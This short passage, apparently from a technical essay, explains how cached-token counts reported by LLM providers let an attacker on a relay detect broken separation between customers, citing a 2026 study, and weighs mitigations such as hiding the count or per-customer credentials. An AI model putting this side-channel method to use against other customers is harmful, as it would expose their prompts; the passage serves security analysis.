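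An attacker on a relay may not need to time responses. Providers can report how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache, and *KeyPooling* (2026) uses that count to measure where relays break the separation between customers. A slow network doesn't affect the count. A provider could hide it, but developers need it to see whether caching is saving them money. A relay could instead keep its customers apart by using separate credentials for each, but it would lose the savings from prompts they have in common.
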